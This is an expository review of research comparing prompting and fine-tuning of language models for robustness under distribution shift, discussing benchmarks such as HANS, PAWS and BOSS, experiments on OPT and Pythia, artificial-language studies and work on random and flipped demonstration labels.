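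The older text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on PAWS with the same number of demonstrations, about the same as fine-tuned BERT. Its weights were also frozen, so freezing the weights is not enough to make a model robust. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. Its 8.0-point gap was smaller than code-davinci-002's, but only because it did badly on both datasets.

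With four demonstrations instead of 16, code-davinci-002 dropped from 83.5% to 78.2% on QQP but rose from 73.7% to 80.5% on PAWS. Awadalla and colleagues similarly found that effective robustness declined when they fine-tuned on more examples, although here no weights changed. This is one comparison with randomly chosen demonstrations, so the result may be due to chance, but it suggests that a prompt can also make a model rely more on the regularities of one dataset.

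RoBERTa scored higher than GPT-3 on both MNLI and HANS, by 11.5 and 1.8 points respectively. Only the gap between MNLI and HANS scores favours prompting, and GPT-3's gap was small mainly because its MNLI score was lower. The gap is also a poor measure here because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so a model that guessed would go from about 33% to 50% and appear to improve under the shift.

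GPT-3's average on HANS also combines very different scores for the three heuristics. On non-entailment pairs, it scored 96.9% for lexical overlap, 53.7% for subsequence and 42.2% for constituent. On entailment pairs, it scored between 84.0% and 87.9% for all three. GPT-3 therefore mostly avoided the errors that the lexical overlap heuristic causes, whereas the smaller BERT got 84% of such items wrong in 2019. But GPT-3 still got more than half of the non-entailment constituent items wrong, such as whether "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Si and colleagues think that these errors most likely come from pretraining. GPT-3's performance also fell less than that of fine-tuned models when they tested it on altered inputs.

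### Five tasks in BOSS

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to tasks such as detecting toxic comments and entity recognition, which means finding the names of people and places in text. Its benchmark, BOSS, contains 20 datasets, with one in-distribution and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on all the in-distribution data with larger models prompted with in-distribution demonstrations. In the table, each OOD figure is the average over a task's three OOD datasets.

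| Task | Small fine-tuned model: ID | Small fine-tuned model: OOD | Prompted LLaMA-7B: ID | Prompted LLaMA-7B: OOD | Prompted text-davinci-003: ID | Prompted text-davinci-003: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.3 | 52.3 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 59.6 | 89.7 | 47.8 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
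| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored lower than the small fine-tuned models on all five in-distribution datasets but had a higher OOD average on four of the five tasks. The advantage here is in the OOD scores themselves, so it does not depend on a trend line or on the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores. Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers should fine-tune for familiar data and prompt a large model for unfamiliar data.

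The advice does not hold everywhere, though. The small fine-tuned models won on six of the 15 OOD datasets, including all three for entity recognition. They also scored 63.3 against 53.3 on WANLI, a set of NLI pairs that GPT-3 generated from patterns in MNLI, and 63.8 against 54.8 on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. In entity recognition, a model must learn which spans to mark and how to label them, and it may learn these conventions better from a large training set than from a handful of demonstrations. WANLI's close relation to MNLI may have helped the models fine-tuned on MNLI.

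LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, did worse out of distribution (OOD) than the small fine-tuned models on every task. Yuan and colleagues tested only one model, the three-billion-parameter T5-3B, both fine-tuned on the full data and prompted with demonstrations. It scored higher with fine-tuning on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets. However, T5-3B was poor at in-context learning, and demonstrations never raised its score above its zero-shot result. As with the older versions of GPT-3, prompting was competitive only when the model was capable enough.

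The way BOSS was built also put fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues wanted difficult shifts, since easy ones would make the benchmark less useful. They trained a model on each in-distribution dataset and preferred the candidate test sets on which its score fell most, though they also considered similarity to the training data. For sentiment analysis, they fine-tuned a version of T5 on Amazon reviews. It scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, and they left both datasets out of the benchmark. They included DynaSent, SemEval and SST, on which it scored 47.4%, 49.9% and 75.2%. Because the datasets were chosen partly for a fine-tuned model's failures, comparisons on them will probably exaggerate the average benefit of prompting.

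BOSS partly supports the finding that the source of the demonstrations makes little difference. For gpt-3.5-turbo, demonstrations from the in-distribution dataset were about as good as demonstrations from the test dataset's own training data. For LLaMA-7B and text-davinci-003, the in-distribution demonstrations were usually better. Question answering was the exception. On NewsQA, gpt-3.5-turbo's score rose from 50.4 to 56.6 when its demonstrations came from NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such examples give the model more precise instructions about question style and length.

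Like Awadalla and colleagues, they found no reliable benefit from methods meant to make fine-tuning more robust. Of the five they tried, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. They also caution that the prompted models' pretraining data might have included some of the test data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still tend to favour large prompted models over small fine-tuned ones when the data change. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one team's entries in a text-analysis competition. One task was to judge whether an AI model's reasoning in response to a user's query was safe. The training examples were long and in a single language, while the test examples were much shorter and covered more than 15 languages. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, fell from a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label)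 of 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in the test.

A group of five prompted models scored higher on the same test, at 0.551. The team then split the task in two, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether the query was harmful and checking the response for a refusal using a list of phrases in 22 languages. Labelling a case unsafe when the query was harmful and no refusal appeared raised the score to 0.640. Combining this rule with several other prompted judgements raised it to 0.660, which placed third of seven teams. The winning team scored 0.75, but Condrey does not describe its method. Prompting was therefore part of a better system, but some of the improvement came from redesigning the task.

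The team's other task, telling human solutions from AI-written ones, illustrates how a classifier can go wrong when its training data are narrow. All the training data were mathematical, while 84% of the test data came from other fields such as business and finance. A "Final Answer" heading typical of the DeepSeek-R1 model was a strong clue in training but never appeared in the test data. Even after the team removed this and similar clues, its trained classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, scored only 0.69.

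Two prompted open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, scored only slightly better, at 0.72. The team won this task with 0.85 by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and using the trained classifier's output when the two disagreed. The choice of prompted model mattered more than the switch from training to prompting.

Work on larger fine-tuned models also supports the claim that training on one dataset can harm performance on others. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large language models on NLI data improved in-distribution results but caused a large drop in OOD performance. Choosing more complex training examples improved results on difficult OOD datasets, so the damage depends partly on the data. The study also found that recent autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right as GPT-3 does, were substantially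 more robust than encoder models such as BERT. Comparisons that use BERT or RoBERTa to represent fine-tuning may therefore understate how robust fine-tuned models can now be.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers. It found large zero-shot models preferable to fine-tuned ones when the only training data came from another domain. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model Latxa slightly improved its grading of qualities such as conciseness and readability but generally worsened its grading of others, including factuality. Fine-tuning can thus have different effects within a single task, which an average score may hide.

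Fine-tuned models can be more accurate than prompted ones when there is no distribution shift. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, the weakest of three fine-tuned models classified 72.9% of conflict events correctly, compared with 65.9% for the best zero-shot commercial model, Gemini Flash. The prompted models would probably have done better with demonstrations.

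Several other results from 2026 suggest that the size of the prompted model accounts for much of its advantage. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical tasks and tested them on datasets outside the training distribution. The fine-tuned models did better than their original versions, which had received four demonstrations and constraints on the form of their answers, but worse overall than Qwen3-32B with four demonstrations. This suggests that developers should prompt the 32-billion-parameter model if they can run it and fine-tune a small model otherwise.

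*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) tested models on deciding which of several entities a name refers to. Small prompted models did especially badly, with accuracy that collapsed in unfamiliar domains, and only training made them usable. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check transferred poorly to new domains, but it became the best method when a small amount of data from the new domain was added.

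Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, start from the premise, contrary to the argument for prompting, that prompted classifiers miss some of the robustness that fine-tuning can provide. They trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt, and found that the training partly carried over to new tasks in related domains. But the models sometimes failed to follow a new classification prompt when the data came from a domain they had trained on. This is close to what one would expect from the argument for prompting, since the models had apparently tied the old task to that kind of text. Mixing in general instruction-following data reduced the problem, which suggests that narrow training data does more of the damage than changing the weights.

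*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same models on several kinds of shift. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on shifted data from 57.5% to 64.2% and left that of Qwen3-4B unchanged at about 80%. The fine-tuning used a penalty that limits how far it can move the model's predictions, so ordinary fine-tuning might do worse. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling, a simple adjustment of confidence scores, together made both models' confidence match their accuracy much more closely. On Banking77, a set of customer-service requests with many possible labels, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score by less than one point, to only 19.2%.

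## The case that fine-tuning does as well at equal model size

Most of the evidence for prompting compares very large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. This was Mosbach and colleagues' main objection in 2023. By their count, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is 500 times the size of the RoBERTa model in Si and colleagues' comparison. The two models also saw very different amounts of task data. If GPT-3's score falls less on HANS, the cause could be prompting, but it could also be GPT-3's size, pretraining or limited exposure to MNLI. Mosbach and colleagues accept the result as a finding about those two models, but not about prompting and fine-tuning as methods.

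Awadalla and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among their fine-tuned models, but Mosbach and colleagues object that none of those models exceeded 1.5 billion parameters. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, by Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues, adds that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes over the data, which may have been too few.

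### Sixteen examples and seven sizes of OPT

To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, Mosbach and colleagues applied prompting and fine-tuning to the same seven OPT models, all pretrained on the same data. The models range from 125 million parameters to 30 billion, the largest size the researchers could run.

They took training examples from MNLI, without its neutral pairs, and from RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment), an older NLI dataset with only two labels. For both, the OOD test was the lexical overlap part of HANS. They also took examples from QQP and tested on PAWS. In the main comparison, each model received 16 examples, split equally between the labels, either as demonstrations or as training data. Because results can depend heavily on which examples a model gets, they repeated every run with ten different samples.

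Fine-tuning updated all the weights over 40 passes through the examples. Its pattern was just the premise, the hypothesis and a question mark, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. ICL was tested with three patterns, and the comparisons by size used the longer one ending in "Yes or No?". The two methods therefore used the same answer words in differently worded patterns. The longer pattern should have favoured ICL, although only the 30-billion-parameter model benefited from it.

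### The differences by size

With examples from RTE, prompted OPT-30B scored 9 points higher on HANS than fine-tuned OPT-350M, which matches the pattern in the earlier studies. But fine-tuned OPT-6.7B scored 2 points higher than prompted OPT-30B, despite being less than a quarter of its size. Comparing only OPT-30B and OPT-350M could therefore suggest that prompting is more robust than it is relative to fine-tuning.

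The next table shows the difference in average accuracy on HANS between the methods for each model, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that fine-tuning was more accurate. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and must decide which one to test. Mosbach and colleagues report results for checkpoints chosen by in-distribution accuracy and for checkpoints chosen by accuracy on HANS itself.

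| OPT model | RTE, chosen in-distribution | MNLI, chosen in-distribution | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

With checkpoints chosen in-distribution, fine-tuning has a clear lead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters but none at 30 billion. The lead disappeared because prompting began to work at 30 billion parameters and fine-tuning got slightly worse. Prompted OPT-30B averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE demonstrations and 56.7% with MNLI demonstrations. The other scores given here are approximate, calculated from these averages and the reported differences. Prompted OPT-6.7B scored about 51% in both cases, close to chance, while the fine-tuned version scored about 63% after training on RTE and 60% after MNLI. Fine-tuned OPT-30B scored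 only about 59% and 57%.

Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that fine-tuning outperforms ICL at 30 billion parameters both in-distribution and OOD. Their tables only partly support this. In-distribution, fine-tuned OPT-30B was 1 point ahead of ICL on RTE and 6 points behind on MNLI. On HANS, it was ahead only when they used HANS to choose the checkpoint. They describe the results more accurately in their abstract, where they write that the two methods generalise similarly and that both vary a great deal.

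They repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of open models, all pretrained on the same data. When checkpoints were chosen by in-distribution performance, fine-tuning led on HANS by 2 points at 410 million parameters, 5 at 1.4 billion, 8 at 6.9 billion and 6 at 12 billion, and tied with prompting at 2.8 billion. This is good evidence that the OPT results aren't peculiar to that model family. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at 30 billion, where fine-tuning lost its lead in OPT.

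Mosbach and colleagues also found that when they increased the number of training examples to as many as 128, the larger fine-tuned models improved both in-distribution and on HANS, while the smallest improved only in-distribution. Utama and colleagues had found in 2021 that more examples made a fine-tuned RoBERTa rely more on heuristics, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's smaller size. More fine-tuning on one dataset therefore does not always harm robustness, at least for up to 128 examples.

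OPT could not make the same use of extra examples in a prompt, because even 32 examples from RTE exceed its limit of 2,048 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, but Ghosh and colleagues found, on artificial languages, that models with a 128,000-token limit stopped benefiting from new examples before reaching it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint matters so much because accuracy on HANS can change sharply during fine-tuning, as it did after about 75 training steps in some runs of OPT-13B. Two checkpoints from one run can have about the same in-distribution accuracy but score very differently on HANS, so in-distribution accuracy may not identify the better one.

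Choosing checkpoints by their HANS performance moved fine-tuned OPT-30B from 2 points behind prompting to 6 points ahead with RTE examples, and from even to 10 points ahead with MNLI examples. But on MNLI itself, the fine-tuned model went from 6 points behind prompting to 10 points behind, so some of the gain on HANS came from checkpoints that were worse at the original task.

Choosing checkpoints by their test-set scores normally invalidates a comparison, since a developer would not have the answers. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is unrealistic and tested how much OOD data it requires. They fine-tuned OPT-13B on 128 examples and scored its checkpoints on 50 random HANS items. Those scores correlated at 0.99 with scores on the whole test set. Accuracy on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points, so 50 items are enough to reliably identify a bad checkpoint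 but not to separate checkpoints of similar quality.

A developer could plausibly label 50 examples from a new source, but the comparison would still be unfair because the prompted model had no equivalent help. For the prompted model, a developer could use the same 50 examples to choose between patterns and sets of demonstrations, or put some of them in the prompt. Fifty examples is also three times as many as the models learned from in the main experiment. McCoy and colleagues had already shown that training on HANS-like examples can bring BERT to 100%, so a developer with such data would do better to train on it than to use it to choose a checkpoint.

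The fairest figures are therefore those for checkpoints chosen using in-distribution data. Even these slightly favour fine-tuning in one respect, because Mosbach and colleagues chose each checkpoint on the same validation data they used to report its in-distribution accuracy.

### Weak models and a narrow test

The results show that fine-tuning is not necessarily less robust than prompting at equal model size. They are much weaker evidence that the two methods are equally robust, because prompting often failed. With MNLI demonstrations, most prompted models scored close to chance on HANS. Only OPT-30B did well, and only in four of its ten runs. A fine-tuned model can beat a prompted model that scores near chance by learning something about the task, even if it isn't robust.

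The paraphrase experiment is even less informative. Prompted OPT-30B averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS, while always giving the more common answer would score 63.2% and 71.8% respectively. Fine-tuning did little better, with only 10 of the 70 models beating that baseline on QQP. If a model has not learned to recognise paraphrases, testing it on harder ones can't show whether the ability transfers. Mosbach and colleagues therefore concentrate on MNLI and RTE.

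Mosbach and colleagues also used only the lexical overlap part of HANS, because preliminary experiments showed similar trends in the other two parts. The trends may differ in stronger models, since GPT-3 did far better on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap than on those for the other two heuristics. They also report a single average across both labels, so it is unclear how much their fine-tuned models still relied on the heuristic.

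OPT is a poor in-context learner, even by the standards of 2022. Si and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored above 90% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, while OPT-30B, prompted with MNLI demonstrations, averaged 57% and reached 72% with its best sample. If large models become much better at in-context learning without gaining as much from fine-tuning, prompting could regain its advantage at equal size. Mosbach and colleagues expected their trends to continue in larger models but lacked the hardware to check. The return to parity at 30 billion parameters makes that expectation uncertain.

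They did not use GPT-3 because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it without disclosing how the fine-tuning worked, so they could not have ensured a fair comparison. They also left out improvements such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They expected such techniques to help both methods, but did not test this.

### Learning artificial languages

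Ghosh and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not depend on what a model already knew. In an experiment published in April 2026, they had 18 open models learn artificial languages from sample strings, without any instruction. The models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OPT families and had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. None had been trained to follow instructions.

Each language has an explicit grammar that builds long strings from short blocks. In a simplified version with three blocks, the first block could be 6 5 or 6 4 5, the second 8 7 or 9 8 7, and the third 3 1 or 1 2 3. The string 6 5 8 7 3 1 then belongs to the language, but 6 5 8 7 3 2 does not, because 3 2 is not an allowed third block. A model that has learned the grammar should assign a higher probability to the first string than to the second.

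To measure this, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the model's loss on each string, which is lower when the model finds the string more probable:

> loss(s) = −(1/|s|) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here |s| is the number of tokens in string s, and P is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. Comparing this loss directly between the two methods would be misleading, because a prompted model has a long list of examples before the test string, while a fine-tuned model has different weights and no examples. Either difference can raise or lower the loss on every string, including ungrammatical ones.

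They instead used the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s⁺ is a random string from the language and s⁻ a random string from outside it, then

> AUC = P(loss(s⁺) < loss(s⁻))

Suppose a model has losses of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 on three grammatical strings and 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0 on three ungrammatical ones. If we pair each grammatical string with each ungrammatical one, the grammatical string has the lower loss in eight of the nine pairs (all except 1.6 against 1.4), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Adding 1 to all six losses would not change the AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the main experiments, the ungrammatical strings were only one edit away from grammatical ones, which makes the test strict.

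Ghosh and colleagues criticise Mosbach and colleagues for using a measure that is not comparable between methods. This criticism is unconvincing because Mosbach and colleagues checked whether the right answer word was more probable than the wrong one, which is a comparison within a single method. Ghosh and colleagues later used a similar criterion in their own test on MNLI, comparing the loss on the correct label with the loss on an incorrect one.

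Every model learned the language almost perfectly when fine-tuned on enough strings, with an AUC above 0.99 after about 512 examples. ICL varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78, Llama 2 models 0.77, Gemma 0.69, OPT 0.64, Pythia 0.61 and Llama 3 models 0.59. OPT and Pythia, the two families that Mosbach and colleagues used, were among the weaker in-context learners, as one would expect from their results on HANS. Newer models were not always better at ICL, as Llama-2-7B outperformed Llama-3.1-8B.

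On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning grew with the number of examples, although in-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Neither method had a clear advantage on the out-of-distribution test, which used five altered languages that differ from the original in one to five grammar rules. The first change replaced the block 1 2 3 with 1 3 2.

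This kind of OOD test differs from HANS because the correct rule itself changes. MNLI and HANS have different sentences but the same definition of entailment, so a model that learned the definition would do well on both. In the artificial languages, by contrast, a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should find 1 3 2 improbable, and nothing in its examples would indicate that the block is now acceptable. Poor scores on the more distant languages therefore don't show that a model relied on a shortcut. The parity between the methods shows only that neither can anticipate rules it has never seen.

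The methods differed more when the symbols changed. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar of a language but wrote it in digits, Latin letters or tokens that were rare in pretraining. For Qwen-2.5-7B, ICL did worst on the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was much less affected. Changing the tokens had a larger effect than changing the grammar. Fine-tuning can adjust the weights to accommodate an unfamiliar token, whereas a prompted model has to rely on what it learned about that token in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the data contain many rare tokens.

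They also found that the two methods behave more alike when there are few examples. For each model, they checked whether the strings with a high loss under ICL also had a high loss after fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. A comparison at 16 examples, like the one with OPT, may therefore understate how much the methods differ with thousands of examples.

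In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues repeat their experiment on MNLI, with OOD pairs from different genres than the examples. Fine-tuning did better than ICL both within and across genres, which they say is consistent with the earlier OPT results. This is weak support, because it was already known from BERT that changing genre within MNLI barely affects accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues take the result as a sign that natural-language datasets do not separate in-distribution from OOD data clearly enough. They also suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B, which did much better than the other models with both methods, had seen MNLI before.

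They found that ICL and fine-tuning did equally well on artificial languages and that fine-tuning did better on MNLI, but they still recommend ICL for OOD use. Like Si and colleagues in 2022, they argue that ICL preserves the model's general understanding of language because it leaves the weights unchanged. They may be right, but their OOD scores do not support the argument.

### Other comparisons on the same model

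Two studies from 2025 also applied both methods to the same models, and both found an advantage for prompting. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, by Joe Stacey and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, which are much stronger in-context learners than OPT. It compared prompted versions with ones fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from SNLI, testing both on 11 other NLI test sets. In the table, the last row for each model is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by the number of test sets. Scores are accuracies in per cent.

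| Model | Test data | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI (in-distribution) | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| | Six challenging OOD sets | 64.8 | 59.6 |
| | Five standard OOD sets | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| | All 11 OOD sets | 73.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | SNLI (in-distribution) | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| | Six challenging OOD sets | 76.9 | 65.9 |
| | Five standard OOD sets | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| | All 11 OOD sets | 77.9 | 72.9 |

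Stacey and colleagues classed a test set as challenging if their baseline, GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on SNLI, scored below 70% on it. This grouping could make fine-tuning look more harmful on the challenging sets than it is, but the average over all 11 test sets doesn't depend on the grouping and still falls by 4 to 5 points. Each method used the same model, so model size can't explain the drop.

The amount of data might explain the difference between the prompted and fine-tuned models. The prompted models received three examples and wrote out their reasoning, while the fine-tuned models learned from 10,000 examples with labels but no reasoning. Training on labels alone may have taught the models to answer immediately, which would hurt performance most on difficult questions. The experiment therefore compares two realistic ways of using a model but doesn't isolate the effect of changing its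 weights.

The small fine-tuned models that Stacey and colleagues tested did much worse than the large ones. RoBERTa-large averaged 42.6% on the six challenging sets after training on all of SNLI (about 550,000 examples). The three large models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples averaged between 59.5% and 65.9%. These newer models also had much more pretraining, so size is not the only difference.

In the second study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues controlled the data more carefully. They gave pretrained models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and kept it separate from anything the models could have learned in pretraining. Overall, in-context learning generalised more flexibly than fine-tuning. One known weakness of fine-tuning is that a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer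 that B is A. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning generalises less well than in-context learning on such reversals, but found that it could handle them when they were part of a larger structure of knowledge.

They also improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and adding those inferences to the training data. This suggests that part of fine-tuning's weakness comes from the content of the training examples. But drawing new conclusions from facts is a different skill from ignoring a misleading cue, so these results do not directly contradict those on HANS.

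Smaller studies have mixed results. *Instruction Tuning Vs. In-Context Learning* (2024) gave Llama 3 the same few examples by both methods on tasks from computational social science. With one example, ICL averaged 88.4 on identifying complaints and 43.4 on sarcasm, compared with 81.8 and 35.1 for instruction tuning. These are in-distribution scores, but they suggest that fine-tuning's early lead over ICL with OPT may not carry over to newer models. The same model family was the weakest at learning artificial languages from a prompt, so its higher ICL scores here may come more from earlier training on complaints and sarcasm than from the example in the prompt.

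*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) favours fine-tuning on a narrower kind of shift, changes in prompt wording. It tested small models on film reviews using three prompt formats. With prompting alone, accuracy was stable between two of the formats but differed across all three. After fine-tuning with one format, the gap disappeared, even on formats not used in training.

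Newer and larger fine-tuned models still rely on shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MNLI after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI, but 69.6% on HANS overall. It got 99.9% of the HANS entailment items right and only 39.2% of the non-entailment items. Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1% right, respectively. Both models did much better than BERT, which averaged about 12% on the non-entailment items in 2019, but they still gave the answer that the heuristics predict on more than half of those items. The study had no prompted versions for comparison, so it can't show whether ICL would have avoided these errors.

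A convincing test would start with a recent model that is good at ICL and give it the same examples by both methods, in amounts from 16 to several thousand. The model should write out its reasoning under both methods or neither. Both methods should have the same access to OOD data, so if fine-tuning can use 50 labelled examples to choose a checkpoint, prompting can use them to choose a pattern and demonstrations. The tests should include all of HANS, with separate scores for each label, as well as new domains and items written after the model's pretraining. If prompting still had higher OOD scores, differences in model size or data could not explain its advantage. If the two methods scored about the same on every test and both were well above chance, the results would support Mosbach and colleagues' position, which the OPT results could not do because OPT was too weak.

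## The case that prompting's robustness comes from pretraining

Those who hold the third position can accept that prompted models often lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones when the data change, but they disagree about the reason. They argue that demonstrations mostly tell a model which task to do, and that the model learned to do it in pretraining. If so, it should matter little which dataset the demonstrations come from. A small robustness gap may then mean only that the model learned little from the source dataset, not that prompting taught it the task in a more general way.

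Suppose a model is given sixteen MNLI demonstrations and then a pair from HANS. On this account, the demonstrations show that the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another and that the answer must be "Yes" or "No". The judgement itself relies on what the model learned about implication in pretraining. Si and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 averaged about the same with source and target demonstrations fits this account well.

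If the first position is right and prompting is robust because it leaves the weights unchanged, it should be robust on any task the model can do, including unfamiliar ones. If the robustness comes from pretraining, it should disappear on tasks for which pretraining did not prepare the model, and it should vary between models with different pretraining even when they get the same prompt.

### Recognising a task and learning one

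Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two things that a model can do with demonstrations. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task from the kind of inputs and the set of labels, then answers from its pretraining prior. In task learning, it works out from the demonstrations which inputs go with which labels. A model that can only recognise tasks satisfies

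> p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

where x is the test input, y is a possible answer and the K demonstrations pair inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The right-hand side keeps the inputs and the labels but drops the information about which belongs to which. Such a model would still do sentiment analysis correctly if a demonstration labelled "The movie is great" as negative.

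The distinction leads to different predictions for four changes to a prompt, given here for a task with two labels.

| Change | If the model only recognises tasks | If it learns the task from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls towards 50% |
| Flipped labels (every "Yes" becomes "No" and vice versa) | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls below 50% |
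| Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar" | Accuracy is about 50% | Accuracy stays high |
| A task unlike any in pretraining | Accuracy is about 50% | Accuracy rises with more demonstrations |

### Random labels

Much of the support for the third position comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). They gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations each from a range of classification and multiple-choice datasets, then replaced every label with a random one. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most of their tests with entirely wrong labels, the models kept over 90% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J on classification, which lost nearly 10%.

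Using more than eight demonstrations made little difference, whether the labels were correct or random. One would expect this if demonstrations mainly identify the task, since a few examples are enough for that. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, their models did not learn new tasks from a prompt. They noted that in-context learning may therefore fail on any task whose input-label relation the model has not already captured.

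However, several of their models were no better than chance on many of the classification datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose there. Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's probabilities. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model's answer stays the same, but the logarithm of that probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore repeated the experiment, measuring log probabilities and using as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. Random labels made the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, worse on all nine tasks. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, so the probability itself typically fell by about 40%. On RTE, the older of the two NLI datasets in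 Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, the average log probability fell by 0.22, a typical drop in probability of about 20%. Random labels also made smaller models worse on most of the tasks that they could do better than chance.

The two sets of results are compatible because the harm from random labels grew with model size and the number of demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

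Pan and colleagues found the same dependence on size when they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as the models or the number of demonstrations grew. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With correct labels, larger models did better, and the gap between their scores with correct and random labels widened. Recognition thus emerges in small models and improves little, while larger models also make increasing use of the labels.

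The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Flipping the labels in the demonstrations sets them against the pretraining prior. If the test answers stay unflipped, a model that scores 90% with correct labels should score 10% when it follows flipped labels perfectly. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer in most cases. The original GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter one, fell no lower than chance.

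A model that can only recognise tasks could not score 22.5%. But perfect reversal would have brought text-davinci-002 down to 9.7%, so its prior may still have influenced some answers. Kossen and colleagues found a stronger limit in the Llama and Falcon models. When the labels contradicted the models' initial preferences, performance stopped improving before the models fully followed the demonstrations. Additional instructions helped, but none the researchers tried solved the problem.

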